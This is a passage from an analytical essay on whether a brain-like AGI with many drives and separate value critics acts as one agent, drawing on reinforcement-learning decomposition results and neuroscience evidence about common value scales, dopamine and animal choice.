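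Engineers already use this equivalence. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan and Archer, 2022) describes a system at Sony AI whose critic has a separate output for each component of the reward. Each output has its own prediction error, and a set of weights combines the outputs to train one policy. MacGlashan and Archer report no loss in overall performance, and they use the breakdown to find faults in training. Since several value functions can train a single policy, the number of critics is a poor measure of the number of agents.

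The equality holds only if all the drives share one discount. Suppose appetite's critic multiplies a reward by 0.5 for each day of delay, and health's critic multiplies it by 0.9. Eating a cake brings appetite 10 on the day, and refusing it brings health 8 a day later. On the evening before, eating the cake is worth 5 and refusing it about 6.5, so the system plans to refuse. When the cake arrives, eating it is worth 10 and refusing it 7.2, so the system eats it. With a single discount, the passing of a day could not reverse the ranking. Weights that vary with the state of the body cause a similar problem if the system applies today's weights to next week's rewards. A system that gives food no weight while it is nauseous would assign no value to ordering a cake for next week. In these cases the system fails the test of consistency because its evaluations at different times conflict, not because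 appetite and health have become two agents.

### Waiting at the crossroads

The equality also requires every critic to predict reward under the same policy, and separate critics can be badly wrong when they don't. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies a design in which each "subagent" has its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent sends its Q-values for all possible actions to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The whole system arrives at the best policy for the total reward when the subagents use a learning method called Sarsa, but not when they use Q-learning, another standard method.

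The two methods differ in one term. When action $a$ leads to a new situation $s'$, both move the critic's old forecast towards a target:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r_j + \gamma \max_{b} Q_j(s', b)$$

In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action that the whole system takes next. In Q-learning, it is the action that would be best for drive $j$, even if the system never takes it. This causes no problem for a learner with one critic, because the learner can take the best action when the time comes. But if a hunger critic shares a body with a thirst critic, its forecasts will be wrong, because Q-learning calculates them as if hunger alone controlled every action from the next step on.

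A machine is at a crossroads, with food worth 10 to the left and water worth 10 to the right. Either trip ends the episode, so the machine can have only one. It can also wait, which brings no reward and delays everything by one step. The discount factor is 0.9. If the critics have learned by Q-learning, the hunger critic scores waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9, calculated as if the machine will go left on the next step. The thirst critic also scores waiting at 9, but calculated as if the machine will go right.

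| | Go left | Go right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger critic | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Thirst critic | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Sum of the two | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| One critic trained on the total reward | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The machine with two critics waits. At the next step its situation and scores are the same, so it waits again, and it never eats or drinks. The machine with one critic sets off at once, because the most it can get after waiting is a single reward of 10, one step later.

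If the two critics learned by Sarsa, the machine would eventually stop waiting. Suppose they start with the scores in the table and a learning rate of 1. The machine waits, and its next action is to wait again, so each critic's score for waiting drops from 9 to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. After six waits, the two scores add up to about 9.6, which is less than 10, so the machine picks a direction and goes.

The crossroads is a worked version of a case in Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, who call a situation of this kind an *attractor*. They compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it is exactly as hungry as it is thirsty, and point out an important difference. The donkey is stuck on a tie, which a coin toss would break. At the crossroads there is no tie between waiting and going, since 18 beats 10, and adding randomness doesn't remove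 the problem. The two rewards needn't be equal either. With rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, waiting wins whenever

$$\gamma\,(r_1 + r_2) > \max(r_1, r_2)$$

If food is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, a sip of water worth 2 is enough to keep the machine from the food, since 0.9 × (10 + 2) = 10.8, which is more than 10.

The trap can also occur without the artificial rule that one trip ends everything. In another example from Laroche and colleagues, a player on a grid has a wall to its south and three pieces of fruit around it, placed so that a step towards any one of them is a step away from the other two. For any discount between 0.5 and 1, walking south into the wall has the highest summed score, so the player does it over and over.

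They found the same behaviour in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with two randomly moving ghosts and up to 75 pieces of fruit in an 11-by-11 maze. Each fruit is worth 1 point, and each touch from a ghost loses 10. The system had one critic for every place where a fruit might be. When each critic's forecast assumed that the critic itself would control later moves and the discount factor was 0.9, Pac-Boy went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghosts perfectly. With the discount factor cut to 0.4, the same design played almost as well as possible, because distant fruit hardly counted and Pac-Boy went for whatever was nearest. However, when the experimenters added random noise to the rewards, the system with the lower discount factor could no longer detect distant fruit reliably. A system whose critics forecast rewards under the shared policy did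 better, even with far more noise.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* also contains a proof that critics which forecast the shared policy add up to the single optimum. The machine always takes the action with the highest sum, and each critic forecasts what will happen if the machine does so. The summed forecast then satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

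which is the equation that defines the best possible value function for the total reward, and only one function satisfies it. The proof assumes that every critic sees the full situation. A critic that sees only its own fruit cannot tell what the rest of the system will do next, so it has to guess. In Pac-Boy, critics with this limited view still came close to the best possible score, but they struggled to collect the last few pieces of fruit because the ghost penalties outweighed them even when the ghosts were far away.

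The critics can also share a false assumption. Suppose every critic forecasts what would happen if all later actions were random. The sum then equals the forecast of one critic that makes the same mistake, and no attractors appear. The system is too cautious, and would avoid crossing a bridge because a random walker might fall off. A single badly informed agent would be cautious in the same way, so nothing about the system's behaviour suggests a committee. Such a system can still play well. In 2017 van Seijen and colleagues used hundreds of these critics to beat the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*.

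### Do agents with many critics do better?

Some researchers think separate critics are an advantage and may explain why people seem to have several selves. Their evidence comes from simulated agents that must balance several bodily needs.

The usual way to model such needs is *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which derives the reward from the state of the body. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the approach. Each internal quantity, such as water or temperature, has a set point. A formula combines the gaps between actual levels and set points into one number, the body's distance from its ideal state, and the reward for an action is how much that number falls. Food therefore gives a starving animal a large reward and an overfed animal a negative one. With discounting, an agent that maximises these rewards also minimises its deviations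 from the ideal state over the long run.

The standard form of this design has one reward and one critic, and it works. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) put an agent in a square arena with two resources that it had to keep at different levels. The agent could walk, run, eat and rest, and it suffered from muscle fatigue and lack of sleep. Unlike the agents in earlier models, it was not given a list of priorities among its drives. It learned when to attend to each need from a single estimate of its future discomfort. *Homeostasis after injury* (2026) likewise treats the regulation of the body as a single decision problem, in which the animal has to infer its own internal state from noisy signals.

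Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs directly in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agents lived in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. An agent could see the three-by-three patch around it and its own internal level of each resource. Every level started at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 at each step unless the agent stood somewhere with enough of that resource. An agent that settled in one corner would satisfy one need while the other three levels fell. Each agent had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

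The "monolithic" agent had one neural network, which learned Q-values from one combined reward. The "modular" agent had four smaller networks, one for each need, and took the action with the highest sum of Q-values. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total, and both used the same learning rate and discount.

The modular agent needed much less random exploration. Reinforcement learners usually start by acting at random and gradually stop, and the experimenters varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The monolithic agent did better with a longer phase. The modular agent did about equally well at every length, and with almost no random phase it matched or beat the best monolithic agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the agent pursues one need, it also explores in ways that help it meet the others. When it goes to the water corner because it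 is thirsty, the network for food learns what is there.

Halfway through the agents' lives, the experimenters fixed one of the internal levels at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered. The monolithic agent lost control of its other three needs and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept them steady. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a fuller paper from the same group, reports similar advantages across a variety of environments and adds that modular agents coped better as the number of needs grew. It suggests that these advantages may be why people have so often described themselves as made up of multiple selves.

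However, the 2022 comparison changed more than the number of critics, because the monolithic agent's reward was not the sum of the modules' rewards. If $x_i$ is the gap between need $i$ and its set point, the monolithic agent's reward was the fall in

$$D = \sqrt{x_1^4 + x_2^4 + x_3^4 + x_4^4}$$

while each module's reward was the fall in $\sqrt{x_i^4}$, which is just $x_i^2$. The square root over the whole sum makes the needs interfere with each other, since a large gap in one need reduces the reward for closing a gap in another. Yoshida and colleagues count this as a merit of the formula, because animals show the same effect. But it means that the equality between one critic and many never applied to this experiment.

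The difference could matter a great deal for the test with the fixed level. Suppose three needs are each 1 unit from their set points and the fourth is exactly right. Closing one of the gaps earns its module a reward of 1, and earns the monolithic agent $\sqrt{3} - \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.32. If the fourth level is then fixed at 20, which is 15 above its set point, the module still earns 1, but the monolithic agent earns $\sqrt{50628} - \sqrt{50627}$, or about 0.002. By the paper's equations, fixing one level cut the monolithic agent's reward for meeting its other needs by a factor of more than a hundred and left the other modules' rewards unchanged. That alone might explain why the monolithic agent never recovered. The modular design may also have helped, since all four of its networks received the abnormal reading of 20 and kept working. To find out, one would have to train a single critic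 on the sum of the four squared gaps and repeat the test.

The discount also makes it hard to draw conclusions about more far-sighted machines. Dulberg and colleagues used 0.5 because it suited the monolithic agent best. Their modules learned by Q-learning, so each one made its forecasts as if it would control later moves, and that assumption causes the trap at the crossroads. But with a discount of 0.5, waiting at the crossroads scores 5 + 5 = 10, the same as either trip, and the example with the three pieces of fruit is also a tie. (With four equal rewards at a crossroads, waiting would still score highest, but in the grid world no single trip ruled out all the others.) At 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value, so these agents hardly planned ahead. A machine that plans months ahead would need a discount very close to 1, where the trap is worst.

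The exploration result is harder to explain away, and separate critics plausibly do help an agent learn. Laroche and colleagues also found, in tests on a small fruit-collecting task, that neural networks learned values more easily when each fruit had its own value function. But an advantage in learning is not evidence of several agents. Engineers also keep several value functions for reasons unrelated to competing drives. For example, *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses systems that hold a varied set of value functions and activate or weight them selectively, so that learning a new task doesn't erase what the system learned from old ones.

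### Is there a fair way to add up the drives?

Adding up forecasts makes sense only if they are in comparable units. Suppose a hunger critic scores going left at 10 and going right at 4, while a safety critic scores them at 0 and 3. The sums are 10 and 7, so the machine goes left. If the safety critic's programmer had happened to use units a tenth of the size, its scores would be 0 and 30. Its preferences would be the same, but the sums would be 10 and 34, so the machine would go right.

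Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas argued in 2006 that no method of arbitration can entirely avoid such problems. They drew on a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, set out the version for machines, with the modules as voters and the possible actions as candidates. An ideal arbitrator would satisfy five conditions:

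- *Universality*: it can handle any set of modules.
- *Unanimity*: if every module prefers an action, the arbitrator selects it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: whether some third action is available makes no difference to how a module ranks the other two, which also stops a module from gaining influence by misreporting its ranking.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all of one module's scores by a constant doesn't change the choice.
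- *Non-dictatorship*: no module gets its way every time.

No arbitrator can meet all five conditions when there are three or more possible actions. If a machine with many drives is a small society, the theorem seems to imply that it cannot have a fully satisfactory collective will. This would apply to almost any machine, since even a rabbit on a grid has four moves.

Simpkins and Isbell tested the problem of units on such a rabbit. One module earned 1 for finding food and lost 0.1 on every step without it. Another lost 1 for meeting a wolf and gained 0.1 for each step it avoided one. A rabbit that added the two modules' scores did well at first, but its performance dropped when the experimenters multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten. A second rabbit had an extra learner that chose which module to follow at each step. This learner had its own reward of 1 for food, 0.5 for a step survived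 without food, and 0 for meeting the wolf. The second rabbit did about as well as the first had before the change of units, and the same change made no difference to its performance.

Their solution gives up the non-dictatorship condition by making the extra learner a benevolent dictator. It also moves back towards a single critic, because the extra learner has one reward function, which sets the relative weight of food and safety, and one value function trained on that reward. The two modules become more like skills that the extra learner can call on.

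For a brain-like AGI, the condition to give up is scale invariance. It is desirable when separate programmers have written the modules and nobody has decided how their units compare, or when the voters are people and the strength of their wishes is hard to compare. The designer of a single reward function decides how the drives compare by setting their weights, and a drive with ten times the weight is supposed to have more influence. If the weights are arbitrary or unwise, the machine's preferences will be too, but they will still be one set of preferences. The theorem is a real obstacle to assembling a mind out of independent agents, but it has much less force against a machine whose drives never had separate preferences.

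### What makes the parts rivals

At the crossroads, both machines have the same two drives with the same weights, and both could have two critics, but only the machine whose critics learned by Q-learning gets stuck. Its hunger critic gives waiting a 9 because it predicts a future in which the machine goes left, and its thirst critic gives waiting a 9 because it predicts one in which the machine goes right. The machine can't do both, so no possible future is worth the sum of 18. If both critics instead predict that the machine will go left after waiting, they score waiting at 9 and 0. These scores differ more than the earlier ones, but the conflict is gone. The conflict arises when each critic's values are computed as if its own drive will control the machine later, and separate predictions alone don't cause it.

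Even the critics that get stuck are only partly like rival agents. Each one's scores describe a complete plan, the one the machine would follow if that drive controlled it, whereas a simple reward signal for hunger contains no such plan. But neither critic does anything to give its drive control. A full sub-agent would also need a way to act on its plan, such as by influencing what the machine considers or how it learns.

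Byrnes's design has many learned predictors besides the one for valence, but by this standard they do not compete. The assessor that forecasts "something sweet soon" learns from the tastes that actually followed a thought, including the times when the machine thought of cake and then went for a run. Its forecasts therefore reflect how all the other drives affect what the machine does, as they would under Sarsa. A designer could undo this by training each assessor on imagined futures in which its own drive alone determines what the machine does. The machine would then be prone to the crossroads trap, and more prone the more far-sighted it was.

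## Does the brain compute a single value?

Byrnes gives his hypothetical machine one valence signal because he thinks the brain has one. Brains are the only working systems with so many innate drives, so the way animals settle conflicts between drives is some of the best evidence about how such a machine would behave. Neuroscientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether brains value food, water, money and safety on a single scale.

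### The case for a common scale

If a monkey chooses apple juice over one drop of grape juice only when offered more than three drops of apple, then one drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey. Experimenters can infer such exchange rates from choices and then look for neurons that follow them. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reviews a series of these experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Some neurons followed the value of one of the juices offered, others which juice the monkey chose, and others the value of the chosen juice. The last group is the most suggestive, because such a neuron should respond about equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple. Electrical stimulation of the region can also bias or disrupt choices.

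Brain scans of people provide similar evidence. Levy and Glimcher (2012) pooled 13 imaging studies and found a shared signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, that rose with the value people placed on several kinds of reward. A larger analysis of 206 studies, *The valuation system* (2013), found a similar signal there and in part of the striatum. According to *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026), these regions respond to goods as different as food, attractive faces and moral outcomes, and their activity predicts how people trade such goods off.

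The signals also depend on the body's needs. Some orbitofrontal neurons respond to an odour that predicts a particular juice. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes experiments in which this response weakened after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice.

Like Byrnes, Sripada thinks it is hard to see what else would work as well as a common scale. Without one, an animal that knows 50 goods could need 1,225 exchange rates, one for each pair. A common scale reduces that to 50 values, and the animal has to change only one of them if a food becomes less nourishing.

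### The case against

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv accept that the brain can compute values like these but doubt that it usually does. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), they define an item's value as a single number that can be compared across all kinds of goods and is meaningful even when nothing else is on offer. Many choices don't require such a number. An extremely thirsty person will take an orange over a car, and someone who has to get across town will take the car, without working out what either is worth. In laboratory studies where people can look up the attributes of several options, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next, instead of working out a total for each option in turn.

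The recordings may also have other explanations. In an early experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a middling reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. That looks more like a signal of which option the animal prefers than of how much each is worth. Other neurons in the region become less active as value rises, and most show no relation to value. When an experiment uses only three or four options, the activity of neurons that only identify the options will sometimes correlate with the options' values by chance.

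Hayden and Niv suggest that animals often learn directly what to do. For example, a program might choose among four levers that deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If it learns a policy directly, it becomes more likely to press a lever after a better result than expected, and less likely after a worse one. It may end up always pressing the third lever, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This behaviour is perfect, but nobody could tell from those numbers that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

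People sometimes choose as if they had learned this way. In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won more often and which of two others lost less often. Later, they tended to prefer the option that lost less often to the one that won less often, although the second was clearly worth more. A habit of taking the first and avoiding the second would explain the mistake.

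The two theories predict different neural responses. If the brain stores values on a common scale, the response to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice presented together should resemble the response to one offer of 0.2 millilitres, even if the animal has never seen that pair. The response to an item should also stay the same when the animal comes to prefer it for a reason unrelated to its worth, such as familiarity. If the brain learns policies, responses need not add up, and they should change with preferences. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested whether responses add up. They had some evidence for their view that responses change with preferences, since orbitofrontal activity changes when experimenters alter preferences by methods that should not affect an item's worth.

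Experiments that disable the orbitofrontal cortex have not settled whether the brain computes a single value. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the effects of lesions and inactivation on choice as conflicting, and lists three other regions with value signals where interference also affects decisions. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), silencing the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not change choices. So if the brain has a common scale for value, that scale may not be in one place.

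Sripada replies that learning a policy also requires a common scale. The program with the four levers adjusts its tendencies using a reward total, and in an animal this total may combine food, safety and anything else. The animal uses the scale while learning, even if it never consults it when choosing. Sripada makes a similar point about shortcuts, such as comparing flats by rent alone. Experiments suggest that people learn which shortcut to use from how well each has worked, after allowing for time and effort. Hayden and Niv partly agree, because they grant that adding up different kinds of reward requires a common currency.

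In Byrnes's design, valence determines whether each thought stays, so the brain must use a common value scale when choosing as well as when learning. If it used value only in learning, one standard would shape its habits, but it would have no single assessment of what it is now considering. The recordings and scans make it likely that brains sometimes compare options on a common scale, but they don't show that every choice depends on one.

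### Does dopamine carry one teaching signal?

A critic learns from prediction errors, and dopamine is the leading candidate for that signal in the brain. In the classic experiments, dopamine neurons in a monkey's midbrain fire in a burst when the animal gets juice it did not expect. Once a light reliably announces the juice, they respond to the light instead, and they pause if the juice does not arrive. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) counts the similarity between dopamine signals and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. However, dopamine neurons that project to different regions have different patterns of activity, and many of these patterns do not look like reward prediction errors. This variety fits a single critic less well than a uniform signal would.

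Some of these neurons follow particular bodily needs. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) gave thirsty mice a water bottle for five minutes and imaged individual neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a major source of dopamine. About 22 per cent responded while the mice were licking. A second wave of activity, in 39 per cent of the neurons, began about ten minutes after the first drink, when the bottle was gone. The delay matched the time water takes to reach the blood, and the second wave also appeared when the experimenters put water straight into the stomach. Liquid food in the stomach activated a largely different set of neurons, and a neuron's response to water did not predict its response to food.

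The delayed activity matters for learning. Mice drank two flavoured solutions, where each lick triggered an infusion into the stomach, of water for one flavour and saline for the other. After three days of training, they strongly preferred the flavour paired with water. When the experimenters silenced the dopamine neurons only after the drinks were gone, the mice did not learn the preference. But this silenced every kind of dopamine neuron in the area, so the experiment doesn't show that the water-tracking ones alone produce this learning.

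Dopamine responses to cues from the outside world look more unified. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to one port after a tone that meant food and to another after a tone that meant water. In hungry mice, 72 per cent of 84 dopamine neurons responded to both tones. In thirsty mice, 62 per cent of 69 neurons did. Measured across many neurons at once, the response was about 1.6 times as large for the food tone as for the water tone in hungry mice, and about 1.9 times as large for the water tone in thirsty mice. Activating hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice boosted the response to the food tone but not to the water tone. These results are roughly what one would expect if food and water share a scale and current needs set their weights.

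Other dopamine signals have less to do with value. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that rats' dopamine neurons fired more when a reward changed flavour, as well as when it came with extra drops. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine release in the rat striatum also followed errors in predicting cues that had no value. The balance between types of signal also varies between brain regions. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) found that release in the striatum mainly reflected reward prediction errors, while release in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala depended more on how intense a stimulus was.

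Byrnes's design allows for this variety easily, perhaps too easily. Each Thought Assessor learns to predict its own signal, so a brain with hundreds of assessors needs many teaching signals, only one of which has to concern valence.

### How mixed signals could train one verdict

Even the predictor of valence could learn from a mixture of signals. Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each dopamine neuron computes a prediction error from only some features of the situation, depending on which inputs it receives. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) offers some support: as expected under the proposal, it describes visual responses in dopamine neurons that project to a part of the striatum with direct input from the visual cortex. However, the responses might come from a visual area of the midbrain instead.

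The party example shows how this could work. The critic values "friends" at 4 and "late night" at −1, so it expects 3 from a party. Tonight's party brings 5, and the total prediction error is +2. Suppose two dopamine neurons each handle half of the reward and one of the two concepts:

$$\delta_F = \tfrac{5}{2} - 4 = -1.5 \qquad\qquad \delta_L = \tfrac{5}{2} - (-1) = 3.5$$

A researcher who recorded only the first neuron would conclude that the party was worse than expected, when it was actually better. The second neuron's error would seem far too large. Yet the two errors add up to exactly +2. If the synapses for both concepts receive the sum, the critic learns just as it would from a single uniform signal.

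If each concept instead learned only from its own neuron, both values would settle at 2.5 after enough parties like this one. Their sum would be right for the party, but the value of late nights would have risen from −1 to 2.5, so the critic would assign a positive value to staying up late alone. It therefore matters whether the signals mix before they reach the synapses. Separate teaching signals for water and food would also be harmless if the brain later added the resulting forecasts and each forecast accounted for what the whole animal was going to do.

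To rule out a single verdict, researchers would have to find two parts of the brain that evaluate the same option differently at the same moment and each direct behaviour accordingly, with no later stage that combines them. Inconsistent choices aren't enough. For example, many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but ask a higher price to sell the long shot. Hayden and Niv regard mismatches between measures of value as evidence against a stored value. In Byrnes's design, however, "which do I want?" and "what would I sell this for?" are different thoughts, and a single critic can assign them conflicting values.

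### Hungry and thirsty mice

The most direct test sets two needs against each other. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) restricted the food and water of 15 mice and placed each mouse, head-fixed, in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. On two thirds of the trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the direction of the mouse's first lick determined which one it got. On the other trials, a different odour signalled that neither was available. The mice did hundreds of trials in a session, until they had had enough.

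The mice made long runs of one choice and then switched abruptly, at times that looked random. This behavior matched none of the three simple strategies the experimenters considered. A mouse might have satisfied one need completely before turning to the other, made each choice at random, or always served the greater need, which would have led to regular alternation once the two needs were about equal.

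The lengths of these runs fit a process in which a mouse has about a 6 per cent chance of switching at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. If mice chose by coin toss, the average would be 2. Hunger and thirst affected the odds, and thirstier mice chose water more often overall, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than the levels of need did. When the needs were roughly balanced, mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time.

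Richman and colleagues recorded from many brain regions at once in seven of these sessions. In the second before the odour, when the mouse could not know what was coming, the activity of about 20 per cent of neurons carried information about whether it would choose food or water. Together the neurons predicted the choice accurately, except just before a switch. The mouse therefore seems to have a current goal that persists between opportunities and is represented widely across the brain.

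They modelled this goal as a ball on a landscape with a well for food and another for water. If $x$ is the position of the ball and $U$ the height of the landscape, the ball moves according to

$$dx = -a\,\nabla U(x)\,dt + b\,dW$$

The first term pulls the ball downhill, and the second pushes it randomly. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the strengths of these two terms, respectively. Hunger deepens the food well and thirst deepens the water well, so a need makes the mouse more likely to pursue the matching goal, and to pursue it for longer, without determining any particular choice. As the mouse eats, the food well becomes shallower, and eventually a random push moves the ball across to the other well.

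To test a prediction of the model, the experimenters used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Sometimes the mouse switched to water and kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the light went off, and sometimes it went on eating. The same stimulation in a quiet period, with no spouts or odours present, moved brain activity towards the water state on average, but not every time.

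These results don't look like a fresh weighing of food against water on each trial. But they don't rule out a common scale, because a mouse could compare values and add a bonus for whatever it was already doing. In a standard model of noisy choice, the bonus $k$ that produces a 94 per cent chance of repeating a choice between equal needs is

$$k = \ln\frac{0.94}{0.06} \approx 2.75$$

in units of the noise. A fixed bonus would not explain why mice became more likely to switch the longer they had to wait between choices, as Richman and colleagues found. A bonus that faded with time might.

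Nothing in the data suggests that either need has a strategy for gaining control of behavior, although the abrupt switches do resemble a contest in which one need takes full control until the other displaces it. The pattern of rewards a mouse had already collected had no significant effect on when it switched, and the model reproduces the runs with two wells and some noise. The landscape is also close to Byrnes's picture of a cortex that settles into one whole thought at a time. The mice do eat and drink, unlike the machine at the crossroads, which never does either.

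The mice only partly pass the tests of unity. They take one action at a time, but their preferences are not fully consistent. At the same levels of hunger and thirst, a mouse can choose either food or water, depending on what it was doing before. This inconsistency does little harm when the mouse needs both.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

In the hunger-thirst experiment, needs changed how likely the mice were to choose each of two things they already liked. In 2013, Robinson and Berridge showed that a new need can also reverse a learned dislike immediately. They taught rats that when one metal lever slid into the cage, a solution as salty as the Dead Sea would soon squirt into their mouths. Another lever came before sugar. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but shrank from the salt lever.

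The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats of sodium, a condition they had never experienced. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it. They had not tasted the salt again, and every earlier taste had disgusted them.

A textbook critic can't explain this, because it would have stored a negative value for the lever that only new prediction errors could change. A reward formula that depends on bodily needs, like the one Yoshida and colleagues review, does not solve the problem by itself, because the reward comes only after the salt arrives. Until then, a critic trained only when the rats had enough salt would still assign the lever a negative value.

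Byrnes explains the reversal as an override, in which a forecast of salt and the body's shortage of sodium together outweigh the negative valence guess. Signals like the flavour errors that Takahashi and colleagues recorded could train the assessor that forecasts salt, because they depend on what a reward is, not just how good it is.

Dayan and Berridge argued in 2014 that the rats may instead predict the specific outcome from a learned model and then evaluate it according to the body's present state. Like Byrnes's account, this separates predicting salt from judging whether salt is good. But if the brain could do this for any outcome, however distant, it would not need a special override. The thirsty rats failed to anticipate how satisfying sugar water would be, which supports Byrnes's account because it suggests that the ability is limited to some needs or to very close outcomes.

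### When reflexes defeat learned values

The salt-hungry rats benefited when innate circuits overrode what they had learned. In other cases such circuits harm the animal, and it never learns to stop them. Dayan, Niv and colleagues discussed several of these cases in a 2006 paper on what they called the misbehaviour of value. If a lit key regularly comes before grain, pigeons start to peck the key, although pecking does nothing. When experimenters changed the rule so that a peck cancelled the grain, the pigeons still pecked on many trials and lost food each time. In another experiment, a food cup moved away from chicks twice as fast as they ran towards it and came towards them if they ran away. The chicks mostly kept chasing it.

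Dayan and colleagues explain this by giving the prediction of food a direct influence on approach, in addition to the learned values of the available actions. In a simple version for the pigeon, holding back has a learned value of 1 and pecking has a learned value of 0. Let $v$ be the share of recent trials on which the bird got its grain, and let the reflex have a weight of 0.6. The two tendencies are

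$$\text{hold back: } 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4 \qquad\qquad \text{peck: } 0.4 \times 0 + 0.6\,v = 0.6\,v$$

A pigeon that always held back would always get grain, so $v$ would be 1 and its tendency to peck would be 0.6, which is more than 0.4. It would therefore start pecking and lose grain until $v$ fell below two thirds, then hold back again until $v$ recovered. In the long run, the bird gets grain about two thirds of the time. Getting grain more often makes it expect food more strongly, which increases its tendency to peck. More training can't help, because the learned values are already correct.

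Sripada suggests that when systems in the brain favor different actions, the brain can still use a common scale to choose which system to follow. It would estimate how well each system's choices tend to turn out and how much effort they take. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found evidence for this in people, who relied more on careful planning when the stakes were higher, but only in tasks where planning improved the result. The pigeons show that this kind of arbitration has limits, because a brain that kept track of results would have stopped following the urge to peck. Sripada allows for exceptions to the common scale, and mentions that some theorists treat such reflexive responses as fixed rules linking a situation to an action.

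The reflex therefore counts against the idea that one value governs everything an animal does. It is weaker evidence for a second agent. The pigeon's tendency to peck depends on a learned forecast of food, but it involves no plan for getting food and does not change when pecking makes food less likely. Byrnes's design already includes outputs that don't depend on valence, such as tears and flinches. In the pigeon, such an output also competes with a learned plan for control of the same muscles. The designers of a machine could leave out reflexes of this kind.

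### What is established and what is Byrnes's own hypothesis

The evidence for a division between learning and steering has grown since Byrnes first described it. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), Fei Chen and Evan Macosko use the same two terms and support the division with new atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use. The cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons but relatively few types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more types. This makes sense if the first group runs general learning methods that improve with size, while the second contains many special-purpose circuits that the genome has to specify separately. In rodents, stimulating particular sets of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem can produce thirst, itch, nausea or the urge to breathe.

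Chen and Macosko also propose that the steering regions translate all these needs into a shared currency of pleasure, pain and drive. The atlases can't confirm this. Their cell-type counts show that the deep regions have many specialised components, but not whether the components' outputs merge into one number or whether the cortex starts out empty.

It is well established that the brain has hardwired circuits for particular needs and that some dopamine signals behave like prediction errors. The salt experiment and the pigeons show that learned values do not always determine behaviour. The more specific machinery is Byrnes's own proposal: a valence guess in the striatum, a final valence issued by the Steering Subsystem, and a switch or weighted average between the two. He describes his model of motivation as his current belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

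Part of Byrnes's account could be tested with the salt lever. When a salt-depleted rat first sees the lever again, the neurons that carry the valence guess should still represent it as bad, while the final signal that controls the rat's behaviour already represents it as good. If the brain instead works out the lever's value afresh from a model, the two should match from the start.

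## Can sub-agents form inside a system with one value function?

Byrnes's design contains no rival planners, but its Learning Subsystem starts out empty, and most of the machine's knowledge and desires will be learned. Rival planners might therefore form during its lifetime. Byrnes's argument that neither subsystem could act as an agent alone doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the two parts that the design starts with.

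### Protectors, habits and bids

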